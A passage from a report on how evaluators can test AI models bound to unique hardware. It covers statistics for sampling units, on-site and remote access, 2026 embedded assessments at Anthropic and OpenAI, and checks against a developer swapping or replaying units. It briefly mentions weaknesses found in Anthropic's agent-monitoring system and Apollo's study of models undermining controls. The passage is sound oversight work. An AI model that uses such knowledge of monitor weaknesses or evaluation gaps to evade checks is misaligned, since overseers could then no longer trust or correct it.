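Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or a failure. If k units drawn at random have a mean score m and a standard deviation s, the 95% prediction interval for one further unit is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new unit's departure from the average, and the 1/k accounts for uncertainty about where the average lies. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for s being an estimate. It is 2.26 for ten units, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. The interval therefore extends 2.4 standard deviations to either side with ten units, 3.0 with five and 5.0 with three.

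In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, the original Phi-3-mini refused 73.3 ± 6.7% of harmful prompts over ten noise runs, which gives a wide prediction interval for an eleventh run, from 57% to 89%. The retrained version refused 80.7 ± 2.5%, which gives an interval from 75% to 87%. If a regulator required every unit to refuse at least 70% of these prompts, the retrained design would look acceptable after ten results, but the original would be in serious doubt.

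The interval for the mean of the original model is much narrower, from 68.5% to 78.1%. An evaluator who printed it on a certificate would mislead a customer about to receive one particular unit, because it describes the mean and not a single unit. Testing more units wouldn't narrow the prediction interval much. With 100 runs and the same mean and spread, it would still go from 60% to 87%, because the units differ by that much. Only the developer can narrow it further, by making the units more alike.

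For the five Edinburgh chips in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, with their standard deviation of 0.47 to 0.73 points, the prediction interval for a sixth chip extends between 1.4 and 2.2 points to either side of the average. Ten runs per chip were more than this purpose needed. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* recommends adding independent units once there are enough repeats to measure the variation within a unit. The reason is visible in the variance of the overall mean for k units with r runs each:

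σ²_between / k + σ²_within / (k · r)

Testing more devices is the only way to reduce the error caused by differences between them. With a between-chip variance of 0.22 and a within-chip variance of 0.02, fifty runs on a single chip would leave a standard error of 0.47 points on the design's average. Ten runs on each of five chips reduce it to 0.21, and one run on each of fifty chips would reduce it to 0.07.

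*Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), a guide to simulation software for analog chips, recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over several simulated instances, because a single instance is typically not representative. Ideally, researchers should also train the network several times. The guide's example uses five instances and repeats the evaluation at times ranging from one minute to one year after programming.

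Prediction intervals assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If ten units all pass, the pass/fail results alone leave open the possibility that up to 26% of all units are bad. If the evaluator also uses the scores and trusts the normal distribution, the same ten units support the much stronger claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of all units score above m − 2.91s. For the original Phi-3-mini, that threshold is 54%. This claim is stronger only because it assumes the shape of the distribution. Suppose one unit in 20 has a broken component and refuses nothing. In 60% of samples of ten, no such unit would appear, and the scores would look normally distributed. The normal distribution fits programming noise, which is the sum of many small errors, better than it fits defects.

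### A worked certificate for one unit

*RACE-AIMC*, by Osama Yousuf and Martin Lueker-Boden of WD Research, describes how to certify the error rate of a single analog chip. It simulates six chips with different amounts of noise and different numbers of broken cells, all programmed with the same image classifier. A chip accepts an image only if its highest score exceeds its second-highest by a set threshold, and otherwise passes the image to a digital computer. The certificate limits the chip's error rate on accepted images, with a target of 10%.

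The researchers set aside 10,000 images and divided them into three groups that never mix:

- They used 3,000 images to correct the chip. For each category they measured how far the chip's scores lay, on average, from those of the digital original, and subtracted the difference from all later scores.
- They used 2,000 images for tuning. For each chip they chose the most permissive threshold that kept the upper bound on the error rate below 8%, then picked the chip that answered the most images for the energy it used.
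- They used the remaining 5,000 images once, after fixing the chip and the threshold, to compute the certificate.

The separation matters because a threshold tuned on 2,000 images may do well on them partly by chance, and testing it on the same images again would not reveal this.

The certificate uses the exact binomial bound, which extends the earlier formula to tests with some failures. If the chip makes e errors in n answers, the bound is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would occur 5% of the time. With e = 0, it becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In one run, the chip answered about 3,545 of the 5,000 images and got about 203 wrong, an error rate of 5.73% with an upper bound of 6.41%. Over five runs, each with a newly trained network, the mean bound was 7.83% and the highest was 8.87%, so all five passed.

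The gap between the 8% used in tuning and the 10% limit is a safety margin. When Yousuf and Lueker-Boden removed it and tuned for 10% directly, the chip answered 77% of images instead of 71%, but only three of the five certificates passed. The two rejections are evidence that the procedure works, because testing on fresh images exposed thresholds that had looked acceptable during tuning. A developer who tuned and certified on the same data would probably have reported five passes.

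An evaluator could use much of this procedure on a unit trained in place, but not the correction step or the fallback computer, because both depend on a digital original. Setting and certifying a threshold requires only test items with known answers. The 7.83% is not a forecast for any existing product, because the researchers simulated a deliberately broad range of chip defects and did not fit them to real hardware. They also state that the certificate needs recomputing whenever the temperature changes, the weights drift or the chip starts receiving different kinds of images.

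The certificate covers one chip. In all five runs, the procedure selected the least noisy of the six. When the researchers made that chip unavailable, the share of images that the next choice could answer within the limit fell from 71% to 59%. The share was 39% without the two least noisy chips and 6% without the three least noisy, and in that last case one certificate in five failed. Every chip held the same classifier from the same reference file, but the certificate for the least noisy chip would not cover a noisier one sent to a customer.

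### Faults of the design and faults of one unit

Sampling formulas count failures without regard to cause, so an evaluator who knows the cause of a failure can often conclude more. All units of a design have the same circuit layout, training method and training data, and sometimes the same reference file. A fault in any of these should appear in every unit, so one failure can reveal a problem with the whole fleet. A dead memory cell or a badly written weight affects only the unit that contains it, so a pass on one unit cannot rule out such defects in the others.

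Under Part 39 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders action when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers the condition likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. It doesn't have to find the fault in each aircraft first. The order applies even to an aircraft whose owner has altered the part in question, and if the alteration interferes with compliance, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another solution. A similar rule for hardware-bound models would presume that a fault extends to units with individually adjusted weights until somebody shows that it doesn't.

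Approving a chip's design does not catch individual chips that were made wrong, and even testing each chip at the factory misses some of them. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, reports that the number of defective chips that get past manufacturers' tests is at least ten times the industry's target, for every type of computing chip in data centres. The designs of these chips work, and so do most of the chips built to them.

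A single unit is enough to detect a shared fault only if the fault's effect is large compared with the spread between units. Simulations by Büchel and colleagues include an example where this holds and one where it doesn't. One version of Phi-3-mini, with its weights rounded to 4 bits by a method called SpinQuant, scored 62.7% on multiple-choice knowledge questions without noise. With noise it scored 29.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points over ten runs. All the runs must have scored poorly, so an evaluator with a single unit would have discovered the problem. Another version, trained with rounded weights, fell from 75.5% to 68.8% on a set of yes-or-no questions, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. If those scores follow a normal distribution, about one run in five would show no fall.

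Many failures depend on both the shared design and the individual device. On the Edinburgh chips, the design determined which voltage comparisons were close, and each chip's deviations determined which of those went wrong. The close comparisons were mostly in the network's first layer. In the second layer, the design kept most voltages more than 100 millivolts apart, far more than a typical deviation. An evaluator can therefore use a failure on one of these chips to choose which images to try on the next chip, but not to predict whether that chip will fail on them.

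What an evaluator can infer from a failure also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design has a fault that makes every unit bad, and that otherwise 2% of units are bad because of individual defects. Before any test, the chance that a given unit is bad is 11.8%. Finding one bad unit raises the chance that the next is bad to 85%, because a shared fault is a much more likely explanation than an individual defect. A pass changes the estimate less if the test is weak. If the test catches 30% of bad units, one pass lowers the chance that the next unit is bad only to 9.1%.

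With a perfect test, the pass would lower the probability that an untested device is faulty to 2%, because it would rule out the shared fault. Whether a failure is more informative than a pass therefore depends partly on how easily tests miss faults. They easily miss dangerous behaviour, because evaluators may not find the input that triggers it.

The claim is also weaker if individual defects are common. With a 1% chance of a shared fault and a 10% rate of individual defects, one failure raises the chance that the next unit will fail from 10.9% to only 18%. A second failure raises it to 55%. Repeating the failed test item on another unit is therefore an easy and useful check, especially if the second unit fails in exactly the same way.

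If a developer has retrained each unit individually, a failure caused by particular weights may disappear in the next unit or take another form. A manufacturing defect in one unit may not appear in the others, but the rate of such defects depends on the manufacturing process, which all units share. An evaluator who finds a broken cell in one of three units has learned little about where the next unit might be broken, but has good reason to doubt the factory's quality control.

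### Who picks the units

All the formulas for extending results to other units assume that the tested units are exchangeable with the rest, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks them as different. A developer who chooses which units to send can easily break this assumption. In the simplest case, the developer tests 50 units privately and sends ten that passed. Those ten will pass again whatever the share of bad units, so the 26% bound no longer applies.

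When tests produce scores, submitting only the best units can also make a design look more uniform than it is. Suppose refusal rates vary between units as they did between runs of the original Phi-3-mini, with a mean of 73.3% and a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If a developer measures 20 units and submits the best five, those five will typically average about 81%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. An evaluator would then calculate a 95% prediction interval of roughly 72% to 90%. More than 40% of all units would fall below that interval, instead of the expected 2.5%.

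A developer may send an unrepresentative sample without cheating, for example by choosing the units that engineers have calibrated most carefully, the newest units, or those that are not with customers. The procedure in *RACE-AIMC* openly selects the best chip, which is reasonable because the user will run that chip. The selection becomes a problem only when someone applies that chip's certificate to the others.

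If the evaluator draws the units at random, exchangeability no longer depends on the developer's good faith or on the units being alike. Every set of ten units on the list then has the same chance of selection, which is the only assumption behind the calculation for small fleets. The calculation holds even if half the units are old or come from a worse factory. The evaluator needs a complete list of serial numbers, which the developer has to finalize before the draw. The developer should not learn which units were chosen in time to prepare them. If a chosen unit is broken or unavailable, replacing it with the next one would reintroduce selection bias, so the safe course is to count the chosen unit as a failure.

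The Edinburgh engineers chose five of their ten chips at random, so their results extend to the other five. The results don't extend in the same way to chips from a later production run, which had no chance of being drawn. Extending them to units that a developer makes or retrains after the draw requires a new sample or an argument that production has not changed.

Random drawing also doesn't make units independent if they share a history. Lazic and colleagues give the example of mice that drink from one bottle: if a researcher puts in twice the intended dose, every mouse in the cage gets it. Analog chips programmed in one session with the same miscalibrated equipment are in a similar position, as are neural cultures grown from one donor's cells. Suppose batches account for a share ρ of the variance between units, and the evaluator tests k units in batches of b. For estimating the average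 of the design, these are worth only

k / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent units. Ten units from two batches of five, with ρ = 0.5, count as 3.3. An evaluator who can test only ten units should therefore draw them from as many batches as possible.

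## Getting access on site, over a network or by moving the device

Once an evaluator has drawn the serial numbers of the units to test, they need a way to send inputs to those units and receive the answers. With an ordinary model, the developer provides an interface, and it makes little difference which processor runs the model. A hardware-bound model exists only on its own device, so the evaluator can travel to it, connect to it over a network or have it sent. Each option leaves a different part of the test under the developer's control.

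### Six routes to a device

| Route | Who controls the inputs | What the evaluator can measure inside | Main costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting the device | The evaluator, with their own equipment | Whatever the developer permits | Travel, vetting, time when nobody else can use the device | The developer can prepare the unit for a known date |
| Staying as a resident | The evaluator, with their own equipment | The same, and how it changes over months | Salaries, office space, the developer's staff time | The evaluator may grow too close to the host |
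| Querying over a network | The evaluator writes them, and the developer's equipment delivers them | Only what the device already records | Little beyond device time | Another unit, or software, may be answering |
| Having the device shipped | The evaluator | Almost anything the owner agrees to | Packing, insurance, recalibration, a device out of service | The journey may change the unit |
| Drawing a unit from the production line | The evaluator | Almost anything, including tests that destroy the unit | The price of the unit | New units may differ from those in use |
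| Watching the developer's own test | The developer, unless the evaluator brings the items | What the developer's instruments show | A few days | The developer chooses the set-up and can rehearse |

An evaluator who writes every test item may still not know what reached the device. The developer's software converts each item into voltages or light pulses, and it may also filter the item, or try it several times and return the best answer. An evaluator beside the device can bypass this software by connecting their own signal source to the device's inputs. The complete system also needs testing, since that is what a customer buys. Running the same items both ways would show how much of the system's behaviour comes from the electronics around the chip.

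Over a network, an evaluator can get only the measurements that the device's designers chose to record. For a culture of living neurons, those are the signals at its electrodes. For the self-adjusting circuit from Pennsylvania, they could include the gate voltages. If an odd result makes the evaluator want to measure a point in the circuit that has no sensor, someone has to do it on site with a probe.

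Drawing a unit from the production line prevents the developer from hand-picking the sample, but it works much better for some designs than for others. With chips that hold a reference file, engineers can write the file into the chip the evaluator drew, making it a fair specimen. Devices designed to be trained in place leave the factory with no model in them, so the evaluator would have to train the drawn device to the developer's instructions or watch the developer do so. This would test the training recipe and leave the units already with customers untested.

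Watching the developer's own test takes few resources, and an evaluator can make the test much stronger by bringing sealed test items, choosing their order on the day and copying the raw outputs before anyone processes them. However, the evaluator can't find out this way how the developer treated the unit beforehand. A resident evaluator is better placed to learn this, having also been there when engineers recalibrated the unit, replaced a part or retrained it after a week of poor results.

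### Whether evaluation has to happen on site

Even if no file can leave the building, the evaluator does not always have to enter it, because the device itself can sometimes be moved. Whether it can depends less on its size than on how it stores its weights. The Edinburgh chips from the earlier comparison store their weights in the sizes of their capacitors, which shipping would not alter. The Pennsylvania circuit is also small, but it stores its weights as electric charge, which leaks away. If the board were unplugged for shipping, it could arrive undamaged but with the model erased.

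A journey can also change a unit without erasing it. Some chips are very sensitive to temperature, and optical parts may shift when a parcel is dropped. Metrologists usually test an instrument before it leaves and again after it returns. Suppose a unit's scores on repeated runs of a test have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator runs the test four times before the journey and four times after. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71 points, so a change has to exceed about 1.4 points before the evaluator can distinguish it from noise. Sixteen runs each time would halve that threshold. The evaluator should also compare the answers item by item, because the average can hide changes that cancel out.

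Other devices are impractical or impossible to move. A trillion-weight model would need thousands of today's analog chips, and a single chip sent to an evaluator would hold too little of the model to answer a question. Superconducting circuits work close to absolute zero. Warming one up for transport and cooling it again takes days and can change its defects, so it may behave differently after the move. A neural culture needs warmth, nutrients and the right mixture of gases throughout the trip. A developer may also refuse to let a secret device leave the building, though a contract might remove that obstacle.

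A visit may be the only way to take new internal measurements of these devices, but the evaluator doesn't have to stay for all of the work. They could install their own sensors, lock them in a sealed box and read them over a network for months. For a device that can't travel, a sensible plan would be a short visit to take reference measurements, a long series of remote trials, and a second visit to repeat those measurements.

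Training a device in place strengthens the case for giving evaluators early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company long before release. Developers of ordinary models save checkpoints, copies of the weights at successive stages of training, and an evaluator who arrives late can still ask for them. A device trained in place overwrites each stage with the next, so an evaluator who wants to know how it behaved halfway through training has to test it at that point, on site or over a network.

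The general arguments for working on site mostly don't depend on the hardware being unique. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the term "embedded assessment" for giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of its own employees. They say evaluators could in theory do this remotely, as remote employees do, but they prefer working on site because physical controls protect secrets better than passwords sent over the internet, and because follow-up questions are easier to ask in person. They add that a developer could reproduce parts of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but that the evaluators would have difficulty verifying the copy. That objection is stronger for an analog device, because nobody can reproduce its exact state.

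### What on-site evaluators do at AI companies today

On-site evaluation of leading AI companies began in 2026. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the test found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in a security incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

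Later stays were longer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, with roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access resembles that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides which material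 falls into them. The company compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's six-week stay begins in early December and concerns OpenAI's own alignment tests.

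OpenAI's terms for Transluce are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on every request for further access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI declined, but may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

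*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo accepted. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This condition could matter a great deal with a hardware-bound model, because much of what an evaluator needs to know about a particular unit, such as who recalibrated it, when, and what went wrong, may exist only in an engineer's memory.

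These stays give a rough idea of how much an evaluator could learn from one device in the same time. The table assumes that the device runs day and night, each trial takes an hour and no trial fails. The bounds come from the formula for independent trials on an unchanging device.

| Stay | Time on site | One-hour trials on one device | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 6 days | 144 | 2.1% |
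| METR at Anthropic, March | 3 weeks | 504 | 0.6% |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | 1,008 | 0.3% |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | 11 weeks | 1,848 | 0.16% |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | about 2,900 | 0.10% |

Only the longest of these stays would be long enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, and for only one device. If ten devices took turns on one test bench for four months, each would get 290 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1%.

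#### Who may see the evidence

Restrictions on publishing have already limited what an evaluator could report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of its eleven weeks, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It stated at the top that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

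A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, arguing that the material could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something is no reason to keep it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

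If the results for an ordinary model are disputed, a second evaluator can in principle run the tests again, because the developer can keep the file. A hardware-bound model may have drifted by then. The raw measurements from the first visit could be the only record of how the unit behaved that month, so the evaluator should settle before the visit who keeps them and who else may read them. One option is to deposit a complete copy of the measurements with a third party. Another, suggested in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is to show the most sensitive information only to some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

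Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For an analog unit, those conditions would have to include its temperature range and the date of its last calibration, and a finding might lapse even if nobody altered the unit.

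#### Borrowing rules from other inspectors

Developers worry that visitors will carry secrets away. Charnock and colleagues describe how industries with longer experience handle this risk. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's relevant systems. International nuclear inspectors may be restricted to agreed points in a plant, with an escort from the inspected country. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and take no copies with them. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

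Several of these rules would have to change to suit a hardware-bound model. Read-only access, which is enough to inspect a bank's accounts, would not let an evaluator test an analog device, because testing requires sending in signals, and on some devices those signals cause lasting changes. A restriction to agreed points could stop the evaluator from probing the component that turns out to matter. The ban on taking copies would do the least harm, since there is no complete copy to take, but it should not extend to measurements.

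All the 2026 visits examined companies, their procedures and models that the companies can copy. The visits are good evidence that developers will let outsiders in, that a small team can find things the developer had missed, and that both sides can agree on terms. None of the visitors had to measure the physical state of a unique device or work out whether a second device would behave like the first.

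### The precedent of quantum computers

Quantum computers are a closer parallel to AI models that exist as unique devices. They compute with qubits, which are physical systems such as single ions or superconducting circuits, and each machine has its own pattern of errors. Many can't be moved because they are too large or must be kept very cold, and their makers guard the designs.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any company's approach could lead by 2033 to a quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs to run. In the first of three stages, companies describe the machine they intend to build. In Stage B, which takes about a year, outside experts review each company's research plan and its risks. In Stage C, an independent team tests the hardware.

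This order saves money because checking documents costs less than time on a machine. An evaluator of hardware-bound models could work the same way, using the circuit diagrams and training records to decide which components to measure before booking time on the device. The programme also shows that companies with valuable secrets will let a government's experts test their hardware when they stand to gain from it. However, DARPA wants to know whether an approach can work at all, which one good machine could largely answer. A customer could not tell from that machine whether the next one built is equally good.

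In 2020 Andreas Elben and colleagues proposed a way to compare two quantum computers in different cities by exchanging only ordinary data. Both machines prepare what should be the same quantum state, apply the same randomly chosen rotation to each qubit, and measure the qubits. They repeat this many times with new random rotations. Two years later Daiwei Zhu and colleagues used such randomised measurements to compare machines built on different technologies, including trapped ions and superconducting circuits.

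The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single qubit. A measurement gives 0 or 1. The random rotation amounts to choosing one of three directions, x, y or z, along which to measure. If a is the probability that a run on one machine and a run on the other give the same result, averaged over the three directions, then

overlap = 3a − 1

Suppose both machines are meant to prepare a state that always gives 0 along z and gives 0 or 1 with equal chance along x and y. If both succeed, their results always agree along z and agree half the time along x and along y. The average agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 2/3, and the overlap is 1, which means the states are identical. If the second machine prepares the opposite state, the results never agree along z, so the average falls to 1/3 and the overlap to 0. If the second machine prepares the right state nine times out of ten and the opposite state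 otherwise, the average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.633 and the overlap is 0.9.

Measuring in random directions makes the comparison less likely to mislead by accident. If the laboratories had measured only along x, their results would have agreed half the time in all three cases, and they could not have told the cases apart. For more qubits, the formula weights each pair of results by the number of qubits on which they differ. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so the method suits small and medium-sized machines.

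Evaluators of hardware-bound models can copy the main idea by generating test items at random from a secret seed, sending the same items to units in different places, and comparing the answers without bringing the units together. In the quantum case, a theorem connects the agreement between random measurements to the overlap of the states, but no such theorem covers two analog networks. They may agree on every item in the sample and still differ on other kinds of input.

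Quantum computer operators reset the qubits to a standard starting state before each run and then load a program from an ordinary file, so two quantum computers can receive exactly the same task. A model trained in place, however, has no program that can be loaded into a second device, and it may not return to its starting state between test items. In both fields, two machines that share a fault will give the same wrong results.

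### Knowing which unit is answering

A remote evaluator sees only answers. The developer could have connected a healthier unit than the one the evaluator chose, or swapped units between sessions after a breakdown without thinking it important. The answers could even come from a software imitation. With an ordinary model, the evaluator needs to know that the right weights are running, and good tools exist for this. A cryptographic hash identifies the weights file. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, can hash the program and weights inside it and sign the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An evaluator who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature from anywhere.

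Neither a secure enclave nor a hash can verify analog weights. An enclave on a programmed chip could sign the reference file, but this would confirm only what the engineers meant to write into the cells, not what the cells now hold. Hashing the measured conductances would not help, because the measurements vary slightly each time and the hash would change with them.

#### Identifying the device by its quirks

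Manufacturing differences complicate other parts of an evaluation, but here they can help identify a device. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can control well enough to copy. One common type uses ordinary digital memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 before any data is written to it, and slight imbalances between its transistors determine the value. Most cells settle at the same value every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip.

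To use a PUF, the evaluator records the chip's responses on site, then requests them again over the network and counts the bits that have changed. Suppose a chip's response has 128 bits, of which about 10% flip between readings, while two different chips disagree on half. The evaluator could accept any response with at most 32 changed bits. If the bits are independent, the right chip would fail this check less than once in a million attempts, and a wrong chip would pass less than once in a hundred million.

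If a chip has a single fixed response, anyone who has seen that response can send it again. Other PUFs give a different response to each of a large number of questions, called challenges, and the evaluator uses each challenge only once. For several of these designs, however, researchers have trained software on enough examples to predict the responses. Heat and age also change the responses, so the evaluator may have to allow more flipped bits for an old chip than for a new one.

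A more basic limitation is that a PUF identifies the chip but not the model. If the developer retrained the model overnight, the memory cells would still settle in the same pattern. If the PUF is a separate circuit, it can also prove that the right chip is connected while a different device answers the test questions.

#### Identifying the model by its answers

The model's own mistakes can serve as a second check on which unit is answering. During a visit, the evaluator records the unit's answers to a set of test items, and later repeats some of those items over the network. If another unit of the same design would answer 2% of the items differently, the chance that n items drawn at random show no difference is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so 149 items give a 95% chance of noticing that another unit is answering.

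That calculation assumes that a unit always repeats its own answers. If noise instead makes the right unit differ from its earlier answers on 1% of items, and a different unit differs from them on 3%, the evaluator needs more items and a threshold. With 149 items, the right unit would show at least one difference 78% of the time, so a single difference would not reliably indicate a swap. With 530 items, the right unit would show about five differences on average and a wrong one about sixteen. Raising the alarm at ten or more differences would keep the rates of false alarms and missed swaps each below 5%.

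Choosing the items well can make the check much shorter. If the evaluator has tested several units and knows some items on which they tend to give different answers, a wrong unit might differ on 20% of those, and without noise 14 items would be enough. But these are often borderline items, on which the same unit also gives different answers when the test is repeated. The best items are those that each unit answers the same way every time but different units answer differently. Finding them takes repeated tests on more than one unit.

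The developer may have logged the answers from the first visit and could replay them. The evaluator can guard against this by hiding the identity check among thousands of new items and using each item for the check only once. A faithful software imitation of the unit would be harder to detect, because it could answer new items too.

None of this works well for a unit that changes with use. Suppose the evaluator calls a month later and finds 40 differences in 530 items. A swap, drift or an unannounced retraining would each explain them. A correct PUF response makes a swapped chip less likely. But a neural culture may have no useful PUF, because a circuit in the housing would identify only the housing, and somebody could have replaced the cells. The evaluator would then have to go back, check the seal they left on the device, and run the items again by hand.

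## Testing a device that cannot be copied or reset

Once connected to the right device, an evaluator has to run the trials on it one after another. If each trial takes two minutes, 10,000 trials take about 14 days of continuous running. An evaluator with 1,000 copies of an ordinary model can run ten trials on each copy in parallel and finish in 20 minutes.

By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, ruling out rare failures with two-minute trials would take this long:

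| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | One unit | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days | 6 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 42 days | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 months | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 11 years | 4 days |

Some devices won't last long enough for a long series of tests. The CL1, Cortical Labs' computer with human neurons in it, can keep its cells alive for up to six months, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The cells may also need rest. Schottlender and colleagues gave their culture three hours off after every three-hour session. At that pace, a culture could complete about 65,000 two-minute trials in its life. If it did so without a failure, evaluators could rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 22,000, but the testing would leave no time to use the culture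 for anything else.

Evaluators can save some of this time. If a unit fails once in 100 trials, the average wait for the first failure is a little over three hours, so only good units need the full test. Evaluators can save more time if they know which inputs cause failures. Suppose 1% of the inputs in ordinary use are risky, and the unit fails only on those. Then 300 trials on risky inputs without a failure put the failure rate on those inputs below 1%, and the overall rate below one in 10,000. This takes ten hours instead of 42 days, but the overall estimate is wrong if the unit also fails on inputs that looked harmless.

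Copying a model's state allows a bigger shortcut. Suppose a model causes harm only after three steps and has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each one, so it causes harm once in a million tasks. The evaluator runs 1,000 tasks, saves the model's state in the ten or so where it took the first step, and starts 100 new runs from each saved state. Repeating this after the second step lets the evaluator estimate the one-in-a-million failure rate from about 3,000 partial runs. An analog chip with fixed weights might allow this too, if the evaluator can feed the earlier part of the task back in, but nobody can return a neural culture to its state before a step.

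### What one trial leaves behind

On a chip with fixed weights, a trial leaves behind only the contents of the working memory, such as the conversation so far, and a little heat. The evaluator clears the memory, lets the chip cool and starts again. They can check that this is enough by presenting the same items after easy trials and after demanding ones, then comparing the answers. The weights still drift, but the drift mostly doesn't depend on what the evaluator asks. The self-adjusting circuit from Pennsylvania is a mixed case because experimenters can switch its learning off during a test, but the charge that stores its weights keeps leaking.

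Living neurons have no setting that makes their responses repeatable. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the software customers use to access the CL1. The software guarantees the order and timing of the electrical pulses, but the company expressly does not guarantee "deterministic biological responses".

Three effects can distort the results of a unit that learns during the test. One trial may influence the answer to the next, which statisticians call carry-over. The unit may improve at the whole type of task through practice. Or it may memorize particular items and improve only on those.

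Stimulation can leave traces in living tissue that last after it ends. In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, researchers trained two groups of living brain-tissue cultures on patterns with different timing. Afterwards, each group's spontaneous bursts of activity matched the timing of the patterns it was trained on. A rest between trials may therefore itself affect the tissue, if the tissue spends part of it repeating the last pattern it received.

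Practice can change a result a lot. Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, had CL1 cultures steer towards food in a simulated grid, in five rounds of 30 steps with two minutes' rest between rounds. With the best 1% of stimulation settings, the cultures chose the right action in 39% of steps in the first round, 33% in the second, which is the same as guessing, and 53% in the fifth. An evaluator who stopped after the second round would have seen little sign of ability. Repeated testing does not always help a culture, since with the worst 1% of settings the share of right actions fell from 21% to 16%.

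Telling a culture whether its answer was right also trains it. Schottlender and colleagues followed each correct answer with a tenth of a second of rapid pulses and each wrong one with four seconds of slow pulses. With their best way of encoding images, accuracy was 91.9% without this feedback and 95.6% with it. With another encoding, accuracy was 85.9% without feedback and 62.1% with it. The researchers had used responses recorded without feedback to fit the software that reads the culture's answers, so part of that drop may only mean that the culture's responses had changed from those used to fit the software. An evaluator who withholds feedback trains the culture less, but if customers will use the culture with feedback, it also needs to be tested with feedback.

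### Arranging the trials

The simplest precaution is to ask the questions in random order. Suppose practice raises accuracy steadily by ten points over a session. An evaluator who asks all the harmless questions in the first half and all the harmful ones in the second will find a five-point difference that comes entirely from practice. In random order, practice helps both kinds of question equally on average. An order in which each kind of question follows every other kind equally often is better still, because it balances the carry-over from one trial to the next. However, random order only makes comparisons between questions fair. It does not remove the effect of practice from the scores, because a device that cannot be reset is unpractised only on its first trial.

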